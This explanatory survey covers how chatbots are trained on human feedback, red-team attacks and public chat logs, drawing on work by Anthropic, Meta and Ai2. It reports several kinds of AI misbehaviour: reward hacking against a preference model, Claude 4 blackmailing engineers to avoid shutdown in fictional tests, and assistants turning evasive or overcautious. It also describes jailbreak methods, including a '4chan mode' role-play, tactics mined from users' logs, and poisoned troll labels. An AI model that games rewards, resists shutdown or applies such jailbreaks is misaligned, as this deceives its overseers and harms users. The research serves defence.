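Raising λ from 1 to 10 makes each red-team comparison count ten times as much. This reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a preference model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Average accuracy across the two tasks was higher with λ at 2 or 3 than at 1. The first two tranches contain about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for every red-team one, so a λ of 2 or 3 gives the two kinds of data roughly equal total weight.

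The finished chatbots still showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. When workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred assistants trained only to be helpful over those trained for both goals, but the helpful-only assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the trade-off to having workers pick the worse response, but expect some of it to remain even with better data.

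### Which models were hardest to attack

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models without knowing which model they were facing. There were four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The weakest defence was a plain language model given one example of a conversation. The second type was prompted with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third added rejection sampling to the prompted model, showing the worker the two least harmful of 16 responses. The fourth was trained with RLHF.

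Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger. Rejection sampling was the strongest defence overall, though it often worked by making the model evasive. The largest RLHF model matched it on the preference model's harmlessness score. The model given the 14 examples was not significantly harder to attack than the plain model. This surprised the team, because the same examples had reduced toxicity in earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed set of prompts, which is an easier test than facing attackers who can adapt to each reply.

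The finding about size depends on how one measures success. It comes from the preference model's scores, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to raise. When attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Larger RLHF models may have been safer, or they may partly have been better at satisfying the preference model.

The human ratings were noisy too. For 1,000 attacks, the team had three other people rate the attacker's success. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

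### Comparing successive versions

Bai and colleagues compared their assistants by having a worker talk to two models at once. Each model wrote one response per turn, and the worker's pick counted as a win for that model. The team discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure which response was better. They then calculated the Elo scores that made the recorded wins most probable across all the models. Discarding the unsure cases makes similar models look further apart than counting them as draws would.

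These human comparisons were a necessary check on the preference model, whose scores, when converted into Elo points, predicted much more improvement during training than workers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the preference model scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, while the workers talked to the new models throughout. The preference model's own errors also contributed.

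In a separate experiment on those errors, the team split the data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy to maximize its score from one preference model and evaluated it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other because the policy had begun to exploit flaws specific to that model, a form of reward hacking.

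The team also hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, and workers compared the writers' answers with the models' answers. Workers preferred the assistant trained on both goals to the writers 56% of the time, and the purely helpful assistant 51% of the time. The purely helpful assistant ranked higher in the ordinary helpfulness tests, and the order presumably changed because the writers' prompts differed from what workers usually typed. Bai and colleagues considered many of the prompts too easy to show that the models were as useful as a skilled human.

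### Whether the weekly updates helped

As the policy improves, it writes more very good responses, which are rare in the preference model's training data and which it scores less reliably. Bai and colleagues addressed this with what they call iterated online RLHF. They had workers talk to the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new preference model and a new policy, and repeated the process. The workers' conversations were therefore near-policy data, meaning they came from models close to the one the team was about to improve. The team restarted training each round instead of continuing with the previous policy.

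RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, which would also narrow the data. The team partly countered this by having several versions of the model talk to workers at once. The new comparisons were also harder to judge, and the final preference model predicted the workers' picks 74% of the time in the base tranche, 70% in the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% in the online tranche.

Workers clearly preferred the online assistant to one trained on the first two tranches alone. But the online assistant was trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, either of which could have explained the difference. The team therefore trained two more policies with identical settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the base tranche, and the other roughly 15,000 comparisons from each of the three tranches. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

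This is good evidence that data from better models is more useful than the same amount of data from the initial model. It is weaker evidence for updating every week, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which did not need weekly updates. The workers probably also improved during the project, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Some workers could also rewrite responses during the online phase, though this affected less than 10% of that data. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so it can't show whether updating on fresh attacks would have made the assistant safer or more evasive.

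### Recruited attackers and the open public

All of these conversations came from people Anthropic recruited and paid. A core group of about 30 received most of the high-priority work and discussed difficult cases with the company on Slack. The team also tried a broader group of workers from the same platform, including people outside the United States, and found considerably lower quality in spot checks. Even this broader group was more selected than the general public would be.

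Paid attackers also have different incentives from trolls. Most workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study were paid by the task, and some saved time by reusing a template to request an insulting term for one group after another. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. No worker asked the models to write malicious code. Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they told it to enter "4chan mode". The released dataset doesn't include this kind of role-play attack.

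Anthropic also knew which task each worker was doing, so it knew how to interpret their picks. In the red-team task, choosing a racist reply meant the reply was bad. On a public website, a thumbs-up for the same reply could come from a troll who wants more like it or from a tester celebrating a successful attack. The developer would have to work out the user's intent before using the label.

Bai and colleagues tested a method that could help with this sorting. It measures how far the model's internal representation of a prompt is from its representations of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Given one helpfulness prompt and one red-team prompt, the best version rated the red-team prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time, without having seen any red-team examples. Ten red-team examples raised this to 94%. However, the method detects unusual requests, which can be innocent.

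### From human harm labels to a written constitution

In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which described a training method that replaced human labels for harm with a language model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles called a constitution. The method still used human judgments of helpfulness.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often gives harmful answers to red-team prompts. The developer asks the model to critique its answer based on one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and then to revise the answer. After four rounds per prompt, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

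The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each red-team prompt, and another language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fit a principle. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label, so the label reflected how close the choice was. Anthropic trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The reinforcement learning stage was the same as in RLHF.

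Human attackers still supplied 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335. But the attackers no longer decided which response won, so writing prompts was again separate from judging responses, as it had been for InstructGPT. Some prompts were conversations that an attacker had already pushed toward harm. The revisions gave the model examples of how to continue those conversations well, which the 2022 red-team data had lacked.

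Workers judged the new assistant less harmful than the earlier kind at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, it went back to using stock phrases. For example, it told users who asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Part of the improvement in the workers' ratings comes from a change in their instructions. For these tests, Anthropic told them to choose a response that explained the assistant's objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older type of assistant had learned from labels collected without that instruction. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive, though it was becoming less harmful on a separate measure of absolute harmfulness.

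*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data Anthropic used to align Claude 4 in 2025 was still standard chat data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without examples of the model using tools. That data had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional tests where Claude 4 acted on its own, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since added documents about Claude's constitution, stories about AIs behaving well, chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, and more varied reinforcement learning tasks.

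In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues revisited the problem with the 2022 red-team data by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up an opportunity to misbehave. The rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, it fell to about 3%.

The constitution has grown from a list of principles into a detailed description of the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a "crucial role" in training. When Anthropic published it in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still used the principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so the company did not rely solely on human feedback.

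Anthropic also still uses paid workers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work given to people on data-labelling platforms. The card says the later stages of training aim for the values in the constitution, and Anthropic describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same way. The card does not specify whether the workers' preferences include judgments about harm, so it is unclear how far AI labels have replaced human ones in Anthropic's current models.

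## BlenderBot 3x, trained on a public demo with hostile users

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened a demo of BlenderBot 3 to any adult in the United States who accepted the terms. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet and store memories of its conversations. Meta put it online partly to collect conversations and reactions for training a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Unlike Anthropic, which had asked certain workers to attack its model, Meta did not know which users were hostile. It later released the data of users who had agreed to share it, so outsiders can examine what the hostile users contributed.

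### Who used the demo

Visitors could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any of the bot's messages. After a thumbs-down, they could say whether the message was off-topic, nonsensical, inappropriate or bad in some other way. A safety classifier checked each reply, and any reply it flagged as unsafe was replaced with a stock one. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), visitors also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose.

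The bot made offensive statements within days. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that it expressed antisemitic stereotypes and doubts about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. Meyer (2022) noted that the bot's opinion of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative". Meta replied that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate.

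That figure understates the problem, because most people never press the button. Xu, Ju and colleagues later had paid crowdworkers judge a sample of the messages. The crowdworkers found 1.1% of the bot's messages inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had marked (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023).

The analysis covers 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if the demo's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that definition, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message by majority vote.

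| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages: good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages: inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's messages: good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's messages: inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Bot's messages with a thumbs-up | 2.6% | 1.5% |

Xu and colleagues admit that the 5% cut-off is fairly arbitrary. An average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough to classify it as adversarial. A 2% cut-off would raise the adversarial share to 42%, and a 1% cut-off would raise it to 47%.

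The adversarial group also contains a lot of usable material. Nearly half of the users' messages in it were good, as were more than three quarters of the bot's. The data that Xu and colleagues released includes a filter that keeps only conversations in which the user never triggered a safety classifier. A developer who relies on this filter will get cleaner data but lose the conversations in which the bot was most likely to go wrong.

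Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was probably genuine. Crowdworkers rated 81% of the replies that users had liked in these conversations as good, compared with 92% in standard ones. Thumbs-down marks were less reliable in both kinds of conversation. Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 53% of the replies marked as nonsensical, or with 46% of those marked as inappropriate, and each rate differed by only about six points between adversarial and standard conversations. Ordinary disagreement about what makes a good reply seems to have added more noise than sabotage did.

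The amount of hostility also depended on how people heard about the demo. Before the release, Meta ran a small advertising campaign to test the system. The visitors it brought had far fewer adversarial conversations than later visitors, triggered the safety classifier less and seldom talked about divisive politics or Meta. Xu and colleagues link the later increase in hostility to press and social media coverage. They give no figures for the earlier group, and people who click on an advertisement may differ in other ways from people who have just read about an offensive chatbot.

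The design of the page may matter too. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people try the bot and showed half of them a simple abstract face beside the chat. Those who saw the face rated the bot more favourably on all but one of the questionnaire's qualities. The participants were paid and supervised, so the study can't show whether a face deters trolls. It does suggest why only 19% of the demo's conversations contained any thumbs ratings. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one participant said, adding that evaluation would have to wait until afterwards.

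### SafetyMix: filtering messages or filtering people

Around the time of the launch, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare ways of removing false labels. The task is to train a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when users supply both the messages and the labels. The messages came from an existing collection of 30,000 with known correct labels, so the team could simulate users who lied. Each simulated user contributed about ten messages. A training set had only 200, half of them from honest helpers and half from one type of troll:

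- Standard trolls give the wrong label to 80% of their messages.
- Master trolls do the same, but with messages that are hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so half of those labels are right by luck.
- Safe trolls mark everything as safe.
- Unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

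All of the main filters use the same test for suspicious labels. The developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and has it predict the labels in the remaining part. A label is suspicious if it contradicts the prediction. Filtering by example removes individual suspicious labels. Filtering by user removes everything from a person if too large a share of their labels is suspicious. A developer can also do both, removing the worst users completely and then everyone else's suspicious labels.

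These filters make all-or-nothing decisions about users. A softer method, which Ju and colleagues call Soft PURR, gives each example x a score that combines the two kinds of evidence:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the same user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability the model gives the user's label, and g is the average of f over that user's other examples. The developer sets α, between 0 and 1, and removes examples that score below a threshold. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users choose the same label for an example, which the model gives a 60% chance of being right. If the first user's other labels average 90%, the first user's example scores 0.75. If the second user's average 20%, the second user's example scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would keep the first user's label and drop the second user's.

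The table gives the finished classifier's error rate on clean test data, where guessing would be wrong about half the time.

| Trolls in the data | No filter | By example | By user | By user and example | Soft PURR | Perfect removal of trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
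| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Filtering by both user and example worked best against most trolls, and cut the error rate with standard trolls from 31% to 12%. It also did little harm when there were no trolls. Removing whole users was less effective, partly because it throws out the useful examples that even a standard troll labels correctly, about a fifth of the total.

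Gaslight trolls defeated all of these filters. With no filter the error rate was 21%, and the filters that used information about users raised it to between 28% and 38%. This is probably because every filter depends on a model trained on the same corrupted data. Helpers also send unsafe messages, but only obvious ones. The subtle ones all come from trolls and are labeled "safe", so the data contains no correctly labeled examples of them. The model learns the trolls' labels, and the filters then flag the helpers as suspicious. When Ju and colleagues filtered individual examples, 71% of those they removed were correctly labeled, and they caught only 12% of the mislabeled ones.

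This explanation doesn't fit every result. Removing whole users took out only mislabelled examples and caught 63% of them, which should have helped, yet this filter had the highest error rate of all. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the filter missed the trolls whose labels had distorted the model's predictions most. The filtering procedure also uses those predictions to correct the small validation set that decides when training stops, so distorted predictions could add errors there too.

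The team then tested the idea on 527 messages that users had sent in 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers labelled them all safe, as a gaslight troll would. This time, taking the user's other messages into account helped to find the bad ones. The scores came from a safety classifier trained on trusted data before the demo began, so the demo's trolls could not have corrupted it. Because the test only looked for bad messages, it doesn't show how well the method finds false votes.

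### How much the thumbs were worth

A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, so Xu and colleagues trained a simpler reward model than Anthropic's. The model takes one message, in the context of its conversation, and predicts whether people would rate the message good or bad. They had 94,428 thumbs ratings from users and 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, and tested the model on messages that three crowdworkers had all labeled the same way.

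The model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was 80.7% accurate. Removing users whose ratings too often contradicted the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. The gain may be small because most ratings were sincere, though this kind of filter had also done less well on SafetyMix than filtering by both user and example. Training on crowdworkers' labels alone gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%.

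In a separate experiment that varied the amount of training data, a model trained on just 1,931 crowdworker labels reached 82.5% accuracy, better than one trained on about 80,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding the ratings to 19,312 crowdworker labels improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

These tests favour the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also decided the correct answers. If a user pressed thumbs-down because the bot was wrong about the user's home town, and three crowdworkers saw nothing wrong, the test would count the user's rating as wrong. So the results show that users' thumbs ratings are a poor substitute for crowdworkers' opinions, but not that crowdworkers know better than users what users want.

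For later training, the team mostly used a reward model trained on data from users, crowdworkers and existing safety datasets, including Anthropic's red-team data. Compared with the model trained without the safety datasets, it was slightly less accurate at telling good messages from bad ones (87.5%) but much more accurate at telling safe messages from unsafe ones (98.2%, against 87.6%).

### The Cringe loss

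Good replies are easy to use in training, because the developer can have the model imitate them. Bad replies are harder to use, because they show what to avoid without showing what to write instead. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, proposed letting the model suggest the alternative itself. At each position in a bad reply, the method takes the token there (a word or piece of a word) and samples a different one from those the model currently ranks highest. The loss is

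loss = −log σ( s(alternative) − s(bad token) )

where s is the score that the chatbot gives to a token as the next one in the text. This is the same formula that trains a reward model on pairs of responses, applied to single tokens. If the bad token's score is two points higher than the alternative's, the loss is 2.13. If it is two points lower, the loss is only 0.13 and the model has little left to learn. The total loss adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the ordinary loss for imitating good replies. Nothing guarantees that the alternative is any better than the bad token, which became a problem when Xu and colleagues tried to use the method for safety.

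Adolphs and colleagues also recommended repeating the process. The developer trains the model, has it write new replies, labels them with a classifier and trains again on the larger collection. The new replies show the model's current faults. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, later extended the loss to pairs of responses and reported better results than PPO or DPO on a public benchmark.

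The BlenderBot team tried several recipes on a version with 3 billion parameters before choosing one for BlenderBot 3x. They measured the results with the reward model and with F1, which here measures how many words a reply shares with one written by an expert at Meta. Every row after the first also includes some public dialogue datasets, which did not help by themselves.

| Data added from the demo | Replies the reward model called good | F1 |
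|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All users' messages, to imitate | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All bot messages, to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot messages with users' own thumbs | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Bot messages labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the bot to imitate users, as people suppose Tay did, made it worse on both measures. Training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave mixed results, since they covered less than 5% of the bot's messages. The ratings were much more useful for training a reward model, which then labelled the remaining messages. But the reward model was also used to evaluate the bot, which is partly circular because the same model had labelled the training data. F1, a more independent measure, improved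 only slightly.

### Training in safe replies

None of this made the small model safer. Xu and colleagues tested it on four levels of context, from conversations with no flagged messages to ones in which at least 5% of messages were flagged and the original bot had already replied badly. In the most adversarial contexts, BlenderBot 3 replied safely 64.2% of the time before it was trained with the reward model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and 59.8% of the time afterward. Its safety fell even though the reward model had learned from safety data and rated the bot's replies more highly after the training.

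Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop in safety. The reward model evaluates many things besides safety, so a lively but offensive reply may still get a thumbs-up. Some unsafe replies may also have been included among the examples marked as good. The drop may be partly due to chance. All the safety figures are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 replies per level, and a difference of 4.4 points is not conclusive with samples of that size. At the other three levels, safety hardly changed.

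The team then tried several ways of adding safety to the training.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter model | Safe replies, no flagged messages | Safe replies, most adversarial | Replies the reward model called good |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| With the reward model's thumbs | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
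| Plus one stock safe reply | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Plus varied safe replies | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Plus varied safe replies and counterexamples | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Marking unsafe replies as bad barely improved safety and often made the bot incoherent. Through training with the Cringe loss, the bot learned what to avoid on sensitive subjects, but it had few examples of what to write instead.

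To solve this, the researchers adapted a method from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), which replaces the unsafe reply in a training example with a safe one. Using a single stock reply, which called the subject sensitive and offered to change it, made the bot very safe but nearly useless, because it began to give the same reply in harmless conversations. The researchers therefore wrote several templates and inserted a name or topic from the user's last message, so that the bot could connect the safe reply with what had prompted it. They also added examples of harmless conversations in which the safe reply was marked as bad. With both changes, the bot kept its score for ordinary conversation and gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most adversarial contexts.

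The conversations with hostile users were essential to this because they supplied the situations in which the bot needed to learn a safe reply. But "safe" here means only that a classifier did not flag the reply, and an offer to change the subject will nearly always pass. Anthropic's 2022 assistant became evasive in much the same way. Xu and colleagues did not test whether people who asked serious questions about sensitive subjects got useful answers. They also used the same safety classifier to choose the training examples and to score the results.

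That classifier was also trained on data from the demo. It scored 98 out of 100 at detecting unsafe messages from the demo, compared with 51 for the original classifier. This test put the original at a disadvantage, because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. On a public set of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool classifiers, the new version scored 79, below the original's 86.

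### Comparing BlenderBot 3x with BlenderBot 3

For the full-size model, the team trained for three rounds with the Cringe loss. They labelled the demo data with both the reward model and the new safety classifier, and discarded thumbs-up examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Before the second round, they noticed that the reward model was not detecting repeated phrases or missing punctuation, so they added rules to catch these faults. They also began to accept a label only if the reward model's confidence in it was above 80%. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from these changes rather than from the additional rounds alone.

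Crowdworkers then marked replies to a random sample of 213 demo conversations. They called 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good. The figure rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. A gap of nine points would be unlikely to arise by chance, even if each conversation had supplied only one reply. The final model's replies were less often off-topic, nonsensical or repetitive, and they less often ignored the user's last message. For comparison, the team fine-tuned Meta's newer 65-billion-parameter Llama model on BlenderBot 3's original training tasks, and crowdworkers called 75.8% of its replies good.

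All 213 conversations had safe contexts, so this test didn't measure how the full-size model handled hostile users. Xu and colleagues write that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses in challenging situations, but the adversarial results they report come from the 3-billion-parameter versions. They also don't mention the trained-in safe replies when they describe the full-size model's training.

The team also put BlenderBot 3x in the public demo and compared users' ratings across 957 conversations with the two models. The share of replies with a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%, and the share with a thumbs-down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%. This is a useful check because the users were not the crowdworkers whose preferences had shaped the reward model. Compared with the crowdworkers, the users marked fewer replies as off-topic or inappropriate, but more as nonsensical or repetitive.

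There were very few of those complaints. If the conversations were about as long as earlier ones and divided evenly between the models, the fall in inappropriate replies from 0.15% to 0.07% means a drop from roughly nine flagged replies to four. Both models used the new safety classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the classifier's effect. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they assigned users to the two models at random, as a proper A/B test would.

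The BlenderBot 3x paper describes the model as "preferred" to its predecessor, but in both tests people rated each model's replies separately instead of choosing between them. The results therefore don't include a win rate, and one can't be calculated from them. If the crowdworkers' marks for the two models were independent, both replies would receive the same mark in about 81% of pairs, and a good/bad scale can't show which reply people would have preferred in those pairs.

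### Learning from what users did next

Because so few users rate messages with a thumbs up or down, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) tried to do without explicit feedback in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They took 3.1 million bot messages from the same demo and judged each one by the user's next message. Depending on the experiment, a bot message counted as good if the user replied at all, if the reply had at least 5 or 20 words, or if it had at least 5 words and its tone was positive, joyful or not negative. They also tried judging messages by the number of words and turns left in the conversation, but their classifier could not predict either well enough to be useful.

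For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation so far whether a bot message would get the desired reaction. They left the chatbot itself, a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, unchanged. It generated 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one.

Unlike the BlenderBot 3x team, Pang and colleagues ran a pairwise comparison. Five crowdworkers saw a new reply next to one from the ordinary bot and chose the better one or declared a tie. The majority decided, and a pair without a majority counted as a tie. The study's "win rate" is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 0 means wins and losses were equal. For the table, a separate language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly.

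| Signal used to pick the reply | Wins | Losses | Ties | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bot) | – | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | 32% | 33% | 35% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | 43% | 31% | 26% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | 36% | 31% | 33% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Not negative, 5 words or more | 37.5% | 29% | 33.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
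| Positive, 5 words or more | 38% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | 36.5% | 27% | 36.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The 20-word signal had the largest lead, at 12 points, followed by joy at 9.5. Excluding ties, their win rates were 58% and 57%. Only these two leads were statistically significant at the 5% level. Both leads may be slightly too high, because the team judged 100 pairs for each signal and added another 100 only for signals that looked promising.

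Choosing replies that would keep the user talking made the bot more provocative. When the classifier aimed for any reply at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers liked the bot no better than the ordinary one. Pang and colleagues suspect that it was antagonising people into answering. Each signal was tested on 200 messages, so the increases in unfriendliness could be due to chance. The joy signal halved the share of controversial messages, which probably wasn't due to chance. Most of the signals also made the bot ask more questions, some of them irrelevant.

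Hostile users make length an especially poor guide. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long reply may be a tirade, and adversarial conversations in the demo averaged 25 messages, compared with 22 for standard ones. A developer who rewards long conversations may therefore reward whatever keeps trolls interested. Rewarding joy avoids this, but it could train the bot to avoid upsetting subjects, including ones a user needs to talk about. Meta later trained its assistant on a more explicit sign of pleasure, users' heart reactions.

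Pang and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with crowdworkers as judges. On individual pairs, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers' own verdicts 64.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority agreed 86% of the time. Averaged over 200 pairs, however, both ranked the signals in roughly the same order. An automatic judge may therefore be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot even if it is often wrong about single replies.

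More recent methods use the content of the user's next message rather than its length or mood. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that only 1% expressed approval. Some users also complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request, so a developer who treated every complaint as valid would train the model to comply with requests it should refuse. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on users' natural comments in a fixed set of conversations. It predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning as people talk to it. Ju and colleagues had left open how trolls would affect such a system, and whether its errors would build up from one round to the next or correct themselves.

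## Ai2's open models, trained on public chat logs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data, code and recipes for its chatbots, so outsiders can trace the public's conversations to the models trained on them. Unlike Meta with BlenderBot 3x, Ai2 used people's prompts but not their ratings, and had other language models judge the responses.

### WildChat: free access in exchange for conversations

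Researchers at Ai2, Cornell and two other universities put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demos. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but before typing anything they had to agree to the collection of their data and then, separately, to its publication. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting 1,039,785 conversations, collected from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. The researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and released the addresses only in scrambled form.

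A free, anonymous chatbot doesn't attract a cross-section of the public. About 22% of users were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. Zhao and colleagues expected many to come from IT, because of where they hosted the service, and others to arrive through links on Reddit. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of the opening prompts fell under assistance and creative writing and only 7% were about code, although Zhao and colleagues had warned that these users might ask too many coding questions.

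Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over the logs. At least one flagged 10.5% of users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies, but both flagged only 3.7% of users' messages. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, nearly nine in ten were sexual. Anonymity probably attracted some of this traffic.

The other large public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, appears less toxic. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.1% of users' messages in a small sample, about half the rate in WildChat. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its million conversations cover 25 models and come from a demo of the open chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models and vote. Many of those people came to test a model, whereas WildChat's users more often had a task of their own. The subjects also differ. *WildVis* (2024) identifies a cluster of requests for image-generator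 prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Some WildChat users tried to jailbreak the chatbot, or trick it into producing content that its safeguards should block. Many pasted in prompts that were circulating online. The seven most prominent prompts appear 9,845 times in the logs. The most common one appears 3,903 times but was used by only 211 people. Depending on the prompt, between 16% and 71% of attempts produced a reply that a classifier flagged.

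Ai2 has since released a larger version, WildChat-4.8M, whose later months contain huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational activity.

### Turning users' jailbreaks into safety training

For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, Ai2 and Carnegie Mellon searched both logs for jailbreaks. They took single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's classifier had flagged, sent the prompts to a chatbot with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful reply. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, or ways of presenting a request so that a model fails to refuse it. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt they had kept. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which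 the team grouped into 5,688 kinds.

Nobody had asked these users to attack a chatbot, but their prompts combined an average of 6.3 tactics. The average was 1.8 in a sample of Anthropic's public safety data, which came from recruited workers. Selection may explain part of the gap, because of the public's prompts, the team had kept only those that got past a chatbot's safeguards.

The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has four kinds of example, all written by language models rather than taken from users' prompts. GPT-4 wrote plain requests, and language models then rewrote them in adversarial form, using two to seven of the mined tactics each time. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.

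| Form of the prompt | Content | Examples | Response to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Harmful | 50,050 | A detailed refusal |
| Plain | Harmless | 50,050 | An answer |
| Adversarial | Harmful | 82,728 | The refusal to the plain version |
| Adversarial | Harmless | 78,706 | An answer |

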